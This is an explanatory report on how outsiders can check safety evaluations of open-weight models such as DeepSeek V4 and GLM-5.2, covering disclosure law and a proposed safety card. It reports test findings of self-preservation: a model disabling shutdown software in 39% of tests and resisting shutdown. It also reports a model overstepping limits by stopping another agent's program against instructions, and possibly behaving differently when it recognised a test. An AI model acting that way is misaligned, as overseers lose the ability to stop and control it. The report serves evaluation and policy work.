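Here p is the probability that an AI model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates both ability and difficulty from the full table of results, then converts ability to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. The formula represents ability as a single number, so the score of a model that is good at science questions but poor at rewriting software depends on how much weight the evaluator gives each subject. CAISI gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

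These results cover only the capabilities of the April version of V4 Pro. DeepSeek later paid Concordia AI, the social enterprise that wrote a risk framework with Zhipu AI, to assess the safety of an August version. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, that it and DeepSeek agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the outcome, and that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings.

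Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*, which follows a report in the South China Morning Post, gives the main results of an assessment that DeepSeek commissioned from an outside consultancy. The assessment covered five areas of risk, including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The August version was substantially safer than April's and had limited ability to copy itself or deceive its makers, but it resisted attempts to shut it down in some tests. Metro Libre mentions no earlier DeepSeek claim on these points, so the assessment is best read as new information rather than a check on the company's claims.

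The payment terms deal with the risk that a client might suppress bad results, but an evaluator who hopes for more work from developers still has a reason to avoid offending them. The framework by Tse and colleagues lists five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Zhipu AI, and Metro Libre reports that Concordia AI worked with Zhipu AI in September on the risks of Zhipu AI's models. These ties are not evidence of bias in the DeepSeek results, which include an unflattering one, but they make it more important that other researchers can repeat the tests.

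### Which model did Fangcun test?

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety organisation with core members from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 through the public service, without funding, free computing or private access from the company. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including scenarios about blackmail and access to dangerous tools.

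Most strikingly, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. In a separate long task, it stopped another agent's program to free memory, despite instructions not to interfere. The Straits Times cites no DeepSeek figure for any of this, so here too there is no developer figure to compare with Fangcun's results.

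It is unclear whether all the results belong to one checkpoint. Fangcun tested from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek released Flash-1017 on 17 October, so 13 of the 22 test days came before the release. Liu (2026), in *Early Testers Hail 'Incredibly Fast' DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Beta Tests*, describes an earlier, intermediate version of V4.1 Flash that DeepSeek had opened to testers by 9 September.

The dates have at least three possible explanations. Fangcun may have spent the first days testing older V4 models, which it needed for its comparisons, and tested Flash-1017 only after its release. DeepSeek may have put the new weights into its public service before announcing them. Or some results attributed to Flash-1017 may come from its predecessor. The first explanation is the simplest, and under it the 39% and 2% figures would still hold, but the published dates cannot confirm it. A log of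 the date and model name for each request would do much to settle the question.

If Fangcun did test Flash-1017, its shutdown result probably reflects the weights, since a filter on the service is unlikely to have made an agent disable software. The exact rate is less certain. Repeating the tests would require Fangcun's prompts and the reasoning effort, which DeepSeek says can be any whole number from 1 to 100 for V4.1 Flash. Fangcun warns that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

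### Results without names

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an institute under China's industry ministry, has tested more Chinese models than most outsiders have. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a July 2025 assessment of two DeepSeek models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu AI's GLM family. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, but it does not name the models behind most of the results it reports.

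A reader who knows only that two of the fifteen models are high-risk, and not which two, cannot download the right weights, compare the ratings with the developers' documents or warn the models' users. CAICT also found that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% under attack. Without the model's name or the starting rate, readers cannot tell whether it rose from, say, 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%.

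Anonymity also makes a developer's claims about outside testing hard to check. Zhipu AI told the Future of Life Institute that it had worked with CAICT on "general safety issues". It also said it had given outside evaluators access to a version without safety training or filters and let them publish without its approval after release. If so, CAICT could have named the GLM models in its results. Nobody can tell from an anonymous rating whether the results were good or bad for Zhipu AI. In the same comparison, which covered GLM-4.6 and other models released in 2025, the institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

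ChinAI also describes a finding by researchers at Peking University that is far easier to check. They reported that the prompt "The distance between two paths in a tree", written in Chinese, could send DeepSeek R1 into endless reasoning. Anyone who can run R1 can try the same prompt. Failing to reproduce the result would not necessarily disprove it, because settings such as temperature could matter.

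*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) scores developers on a larger scale, using public benchmarks to rate nine companies, including Zhipu AI at 59.3, DeepSeek at 31.6 and Mistral at 17.9. Zhipu AI's score is close to xAI's 59.6. The Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu AI an F, but this does not contradict the benchmark score because the grade covers how well the company tests and reports, not how its models respond to test questions.

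### Has anyone rerun a developer's safety test?

There is no known public case of outsiders rerunning a developer's published safety test on the same open weights and comparing the results. CAISI's reruns followed this design but covered science and mathematics, not safety. Anthropic used ExploitBench to test a dangerous capability, but with a different measure and possibly different weights from the developer's. A less prominent paper may include an exact rerun of a refusal test, but none of the main evaluations of GLM or DeepSeek models does.

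Rerunning a developer's test requires a published score, the test items, the grader and the weights. Zhipu AI gave no safeguard score for GLM-5.2, so CAISI had no published result to check. OpenAI gave many scores for gpt-oss but withheld the prompts and grading policies behind its refusal rates. Outside evaluators also keep their best tests private, partly to prevent developers from training on them. As a result, other researchers cannot reproduce CAISI's refusal results either.

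Reflection, the company that makes Beam, says it plans to release soon the safety suite described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The suite covers 15 categories of harm. Apart from its agent tests, it consists of conversations written by people, with requests that range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. If Reflection also publishes its grader and Beam's label for each item, a researcher with the weights could rerun the suite and compare the results with Reflection's prompt by prompt. Once published, the suite would be less reliable for judging later models, because their developers could train on its prompts.

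## What must developers disclose, and would stricter rules help?

Most developers of open-weight models have no legal duty to publish safety test results, let alone the settings needed to repeat the tests. The European Union exempts many of these developers from its documentation rules. The laws in California and New York cover only models that took far more computing power to train than most open-weight models did. Even where the law requires detailed documentation, much of it goes to regulators in confidence.

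### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models, including most large language models, since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires each provider to have:

- technical documentation, which regulators can request
- documentation for downstream providers, meaning firms that build the model into their own AI systems
- a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- a public summary of the content used for training

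A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence has to provide only the copyright policy and the public summary. To qualify for this exemption, it must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A licence that permits only research or non-commercial use does not qualify. Chae and colleagues point out that a model card can often satisfy the publication requirement. The exemption so gives developers a reason to publish a card, but the card need not mention safety.

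The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the danger that a highly capable model causes large-scale harm. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the European Commission can designate models below that threshold. Providers of these models must test them (including with adversarial attacks), reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents.

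gpt-oss-120b is probably below the threshold. OpenAI trained it for 2.1 million hours on H100 processors, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If the processors averaged 40% of that speed, which is a plausible rate, the total was:

2.1 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is less than a third of the threshold, although it excludes any computation used to generate training data, which the Commission also counts. Because gpt-oss-120b has an Apache 2.0 licence, OpenAI probably doesn't have to give EU regulators technical documentation for it, despite the model's popularity. OpenAI chose to publish nearly everything that researchers have learned from the model card.

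People who modify a model usually have no duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model generally becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the original training computation. For gpt-oss-120b, that would be about 700,000 processor hours. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation, so someone can publish a copy that never refuses without having to document the change.

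### Who can read the documentation?

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its transparency chapter includes the Model Documentation Form, which Chae and colleagues say is meant to work as a model card. The form marks which items are for downstream providers and which are for regulators (national authorities and the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models). The Code encourages companies to consider publishing this information but does not require them to.

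The table shows who can obtain the main kinds of information under the Act and the Code when the open-source exemption does not apply.

| Information | Regulators | Downstream providers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, size, licence and acceptable uses | Yes | Yes | No duty |
| Type, origin and curation of training data | Yes | Yes | Summary |
| Reasons for design choices | Yes | No | No duty |
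| Training computation and energy use | Yes | No | No duty |
| Safety evaluations and adversarial tests, for models with systemic risk | Yes | No | High-level summary in some cases, under the Code |

A safety researcher who only studies a model is not a downstream provider, so she can see only what is public. Regulators cannot simply pass her the rest, because the Act obliges them to protect trade secrets. The last row lists the documentation she most needs. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must describe its evaluation results, criteria and metrics, its adversarial testing, and any fine-tuning for safety. These descriptions might answer many of her questions about how to repeat a test, but they go to regulators.

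The European Commission (2025) presents the Code's safety and security chapter as a way for providers of models with systemic risk to comply with the Act. Companies that sign up to this chapter agree to publish summaries of their risk frameworks and model reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards. In such a summary, a company could report that a model passed its tests without giving the system prompt or the number of test items.

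The public summary of training content may be more useful to researchers, particularly for tracing a model's origins. The Commission's template requires developers to name the general-purpose models that generated their synthetic training data. If Thinking Machines Lab offers Inkling in the EU, for example, its summary should name Kimi K2.5, which Axios reported as a data source but the model card omits. Developers must publish the summary even if their model qualifies for the open-source exemption.

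### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 33 times the estimated training compute of gpt-oss-120b. The law doesn't exempt open-weight models, but Chae and colleagues conclude that it does not apply to most of them. They note that only a few models, all closed, are known or projected to exceed the threshold.

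Developers above the threshold must publish a report with each new model, giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Their model reports must summarise their risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators.

These companies may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the full version for five years. They must also describe and justify what they removed, as far as the reason for removing it allows, so a researcher would at least know that something is missing.

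New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it now applies to large developers under the same computation and revenue thresholds. These developers must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Neither state requires developers to publish enough detail for anyone to repeat a refusal test.

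### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its policy for managing systemic risk. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice lists the same risks plus radiological and nuclear ones, so DeepSeek may have written its policy partly with European rules in mind.

Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes three levels, which DeepSeek assigns by comparing a new model with the strongest existing open-weight models and with frontier models. Frontier models are the most capable models, and companies offer them only through controlled services.

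| Level | Capability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce risk and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis that shows a sufficient safety margin, an internal record of that margin and committee approval |

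A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after precautions. DeepSeek says it sets its red lines mainly by expert judgement and with reference to international discussion, according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* from Actualno. At L2, DeepSeek must also consider releasing the model in stages, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports.

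The committee must have at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and from teams such as security, law and product. It can choose whether to invite outside experts.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that a model gets a separate level in each risk area. A model with mediocre overall scores could therefore be at L3 for cyberattacks. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent have already released models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks, Actualno reports. A company that removes a capability after testing has to say which results come from the released version, or researchers will compare their own results with those of a different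 model.

DeepSeek assesses the downloadable weights separately from its hosted service. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) points out that permission to offer a model through the website or API does not include permission to publish its weights. If DeepSeek plans to release a model as open weights, it must also test the model without the hosted service's filters, which is a real improvement on reporting only how a product behaves.

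The tests must cover what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether precautions work. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the example of two models that can both deceive people, only one of which is inclined to.

### What could outsiders check?

If DeepSeek published the results and settings of the tests it ran without filters, anyone with enough computing power could repeat them on the released weights. But the policy requires only an internal record of the safety margin. Outsiders can see whether DeepSeek released a model and can test it themselves. Without further disclosure, they would not know which level DeepSeek assigned, which models it used for comparison or how it estimated the remaining risk.

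Researchers could try to work out the level themselves, but the result would depend on the test, as it did when CAISI compared V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.6. If results differed in the same way between two cybersecurity tests, a model could be at L3 on one and L2 on the other.

The levels also shift as other companies release models, so the same checkpoint could be at L3 in January and L2 by June. This matters less between L2 and L3, since both require a red-line analysis. The cutoff for L1 matters more because it determines whether DeepSeek has to do that analysis, and it depends on the strongest open-weight model available. If another company releases a very dangerous model, DeepSeek could place a slightly weaker one at L1 and skip the analysis.

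Testing a model without filters leaves its own refusals in place, so it is not a tampering evaluation. Press accounts of the policy do not mention tests of fine-tuned versions.

The policy is also unlikely to settle disputes such as the one over V3.2, which Transformer criticised for an apparent lack of safety testing before release. Less than three months earlier, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* had reported, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek conducted internal evaluations of "frontier risks". That report makes it less likely that the company did no testing, but does not show that it tested V3.2. Even if DeepSeek kept a full internal record of its tests under the new policy, outsiders would still be unable to tell whether V3.2 had been tested.

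刘 doubts that companies will always follow such voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with their commercial interests. DeepSeek could make its own commitment easier to check by accompanying each release with a page that lists the assigned levels, comparison models, test settings and results. The page would not need to include dangerous instructions.

### The proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose a safety card, a template for documenting the safety of open-weight models. It focuses on a model's heritage, how the developer trained it to behave safely, and how it behaved in tests.

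In the heritage section, developers identify the base model, its checkpoint, and any model that influenced the new one through synthetic data, imitation or feedback. They also state what each model affected, such as coding skill or refusal behaviour, and estimate its share of the training data. This section would record teacher models, which Hugging Face's `base_model` field cannot do.

The section on safety training, which Chae and colleagues call alignment provenance, lists each stage and shows whether people or AI models provided the feedback. If a model did, the developer names it and says how much of its feedback people checked.

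The developer reports the model's behaviour separately for direct harmful requests, reworded requests, role-play, gradual escalation over several turns, and jailbreaks. It also gives the size of the test set, the type of grader and the date. The card also has fields for how much effort it took to remove the model's safeguards and which risks the developer did not test. The completed card applies only to one release, and anyone who fine-tunes the model is supposed to test it again and update the card.

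If Thinking Machines Lab had filled in this card for Inkling, it would have had to name Kimi K2.5 and describe in one place how Inkling handles role-play.

The template is much less useful for repeating a test. It has no fields for the system prompt, chat template, sampling temperature, reasoning effort, numerical precision, inference engine or grading instructions. Chae and colleagues deliberately rank heritage above benchmarks and make the section on quantitative safety benchmarks optional. Their sample entry for direct harmful requests is a 95% refusal rate. Even with a fully completed card, a researcher trying to reproduce that result would have to guess most of the settings. Adding about ten fields would solve most of this problem.

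### The card applied to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is a useful test of the template because DeepSeek has published a lot about it, but in several places and at different times. The table shows how a researcher could fill in the main sections.

| Section | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the base model, so probably the card's lowest category | Exact total for R1 |
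| Base model | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Nothing important |
| Influence of other models | Fine-tuning data from DeepSeek-V3, and web pages with answers from OpenAI's models | Their share of the data and effect on refusals |
| Safety behaviour | Results on standard and in-house tests | All the settings and items needed to repeat the in-house tests |
| Resistance to tampering | No developer test found by Casper and colleagues | Effort needed to remove refusals |

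The figure for training computation uses a common estimate of six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. DeepSeek gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, which gives 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴. Like gpt-oss-120b, R1 appears to be well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The heritage section is harder to complete. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models quotes DeepSeek as saying that it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without synthetic data, and that R1 reuses some of V3's fine-tuning data. But DeepSeek has acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1 could have acquired behaviors from those answers even if nobody at DeepSeek deliberately used OpenAI's models to train it. A yes or no to "Synthetic data used" would hide this,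 so the developer would need to explain it in the card's free-text fields.

Despite this detail, Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company a score of 0 on disclosure of how it acquired its training data. A developer can therefore give researchers useful clues about a model's origins and still fail a strict disclosure test.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 but did not publish detailed safety results until that September, in the journal *Nature*. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) calls DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its own models. People who downloaded R1 in the first eight months did not have these results. A rule requiring safety documentation at release would have helped them if DeepSeek had already run the tests.

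### Would mandatory disclosure cost too much?

Legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in 2011 that mandatory disclosures often fail to inform people. Chae and colleagues mention nutrition labels and privacy notices as examples, and acknowledge that disclosure rules can burden firms, weaken competition and crowd out more useful information. But they reply that the readers of model cards have more technical skill than ordinary consumers.

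That reply is convincing for safety researchers but less so for someone who downloads a compressed chatbot to a laptop. Still, disclosure can work even if most users never read it, because one capable team with the right settings can check a claim on behalf of thousands of users. For example, CAISI repeated Zhipu AI's tests of GLM-5.2 and published the results. Privacy notices have no close equivalent to this kind of check.

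The burden of a disclosure rule depends on whether it requires developers to record their tests or to run new ones. Recording the system prompt, temperature and software version takes almost no effort, because a good evaluation harness can save them automatically. New tests can be very expensive. A tampering evaluation like OpenAI's requires a skilled team and a lot of computing power, so requiring one from everyone who uploads a model would shut out most individuals and small companies.

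A less demanding rule would require any developer that publishes a safety score to publish the test settings too. This would burden small developers very little, but it would give companies a reason not to publish scores. The rule would therefore also need to require some basic tests for widely used models.

Chae and colleagues suggest that duties could increase with training computation, benchmark performance or the scale of a model's use. Computation alone is a poor guide, since gpt-oss-120b is extremely popular but probably below the thresholds in Europe and the United States. Regulators could also consider downloads, but a model's popularity is known only after release, so developers would need time to complete the extra documentation.

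Long disclosures are a problem even when cost is not an issue. The proposed safety card has dozens of boxes over several pages, and Chae and colleagues themselves warn against overloading such templates. For reproducibility, a short file with exact settings would be more useful than many more pages of general information.

### Selective reporting and empty answers

Developers have a reason to report the tests on which their models do well. Chae and colleagues argue that selective disclosure becomes harder if the model card, the licence and the use policy must be consistent with each other. This is a weak safeguard because the same company writes all three. Their other suggestions, including outside audits and checks by platforms such as Hugging Face, are more promising.

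Open weights make these checks much easier, since an auditor does not need the developer's permission to run the model. If a company publishes a refusal rate with its full settings and test items, anyone can check whether the rate is correct. Omitted results are harder to detect. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company can still mislead readers with accurate figures by choosing favorable tests. Requiring all large developers to report results from the same small set of tests would limit that choice.

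Shared tests can also become meaningless, as StrongREJECT nearly has. Regulators would have to replace tests as they stopped separating models.

Another risk is "safetywashing", the publication of impressive-looking information that does little for safety. Chae and colleagues say that they designed their card to reduce this risk, but some of its checkboxes make safetywashing easy. A developer could tick "resists role-play jailbreaks" for a model that resists 60% of them or for one that resists 99%. A percentage, reported with the number of prompts and the grader's instructions, would be much harder to misuse in this way.

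### A licence that could obstruct safety research

Chae and colleagues also propose a revised Apache licence that would make parts of the model card legally binding. Anyone who distributes a modified model would have to state the changes in its card and keep the relevant notices from the original. This would help researchers trace models whose documentation disappears as people copy and modify them.

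Another clause requires anyone who trains a new model on the licensed model's outputs to begin the new model's name with the licensed model's name. Under such a licence, Inkling might have had to be called "Kimi K2.5 Inkling". This would reveal a teacher model, but the name would be unwieldy for a model with six teachers, and a list in the model card would give the same information.

The licence also includes Meta's use policy for Llama 4, which prohibits intentionally removing a model's safety measures. A researcher who did so for a tampering evaluation could lose her right to use the model. Chae and colleagues say their proposals are meant to support legitimate research and create "safe harbors", but this licence would need an explicit exception for safety testing. The ordinary Apache licence already allows researchers to remove safety measures for such tests.

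### Dangerous test material

Publishing everything about a safety test could help attackers, but some parts are much riskier to publish than others. The temperature and system prompt usually reveal nothing dangerous. Most of the harmful requests used in a test are also fairly safe to publish, since an attacker already knows what to ask for. The main exceptions are effective jailbreaks and questions that contain specialised technical knowledge. Replies from a model without safeguards, and the data used to train it to comply, can be much more dangerous.

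Developers could therefore publish the settings and a label for each numbered prompt, but share sensitive prompts only with approved testers. The testers could run the model on the same prompts and compare their label for each one with the developer's. Restricting access would also keep the prompts out of other models' training data. OpenAI did something similar when METR reviewed its fine-tuning method.

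A developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the test file so that auditors can later confirm they have the original prompts. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and changing even one prompt would change it. It reveals practically nothing about the prompts if the file also contains some secret random text.

With private access, other researchers can see whether approved auditors confirmed the result, but they still cannot repeat the test themselves. Most refusal tests don't need to be entirely private, because developers could publish the ordinary prompts and limit access to the dangerous ones.

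### Does better documentation change what people do?

Documentation may affect which models people use. In a 2024 study, Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had poor cards or none. They found a moderate association between the new cards and higher weekly downloads. This suggests that users notice documentation, but a rise in downloads does not show that they chose safer models or used them more carefully.

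Outside pressure may also change what developers disclose. The average score in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, when the researchers asked companies to submit information. In the 2025 edition it fell to about 41. The researchers had changed the criteria and the set of companies they assessed, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the fall gives little reason to assume voluntary disclosure will keep improving.

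For safety research, the evidence is mostly individual cases. The prompt on GLM-5.2's Hugging Face page clearly improved CAISI's mathematics tests. OpenAI also changed its tampering tests after outside review, which suggests that disclosure before release can improve a developer's own work. But in both cases, the readers were unusually skilled and had a specific reason to examine the details.

Chae and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established whether their proposals would reduce misuse. They suggest comparing misuse over time between models with more complete documentation and models with less, though they concede that the cause of any difference would be hard to prove. Popular models attract more attackers, for example, and careful companies may both write better cards and build safer models.

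The effect on reproducibility would be much easier to measure. Several research teams could receive the same weights and try to reproduce the refusal rate the developer reported, half with an ordinary model card and half with a card that also lists every setting. If the teams with the full settings came much closer to the reported rate, regulators would have direct evidence for requiring those fields. The experiment would also show which settings matter most, so that a mandatory form could leave out the rest.
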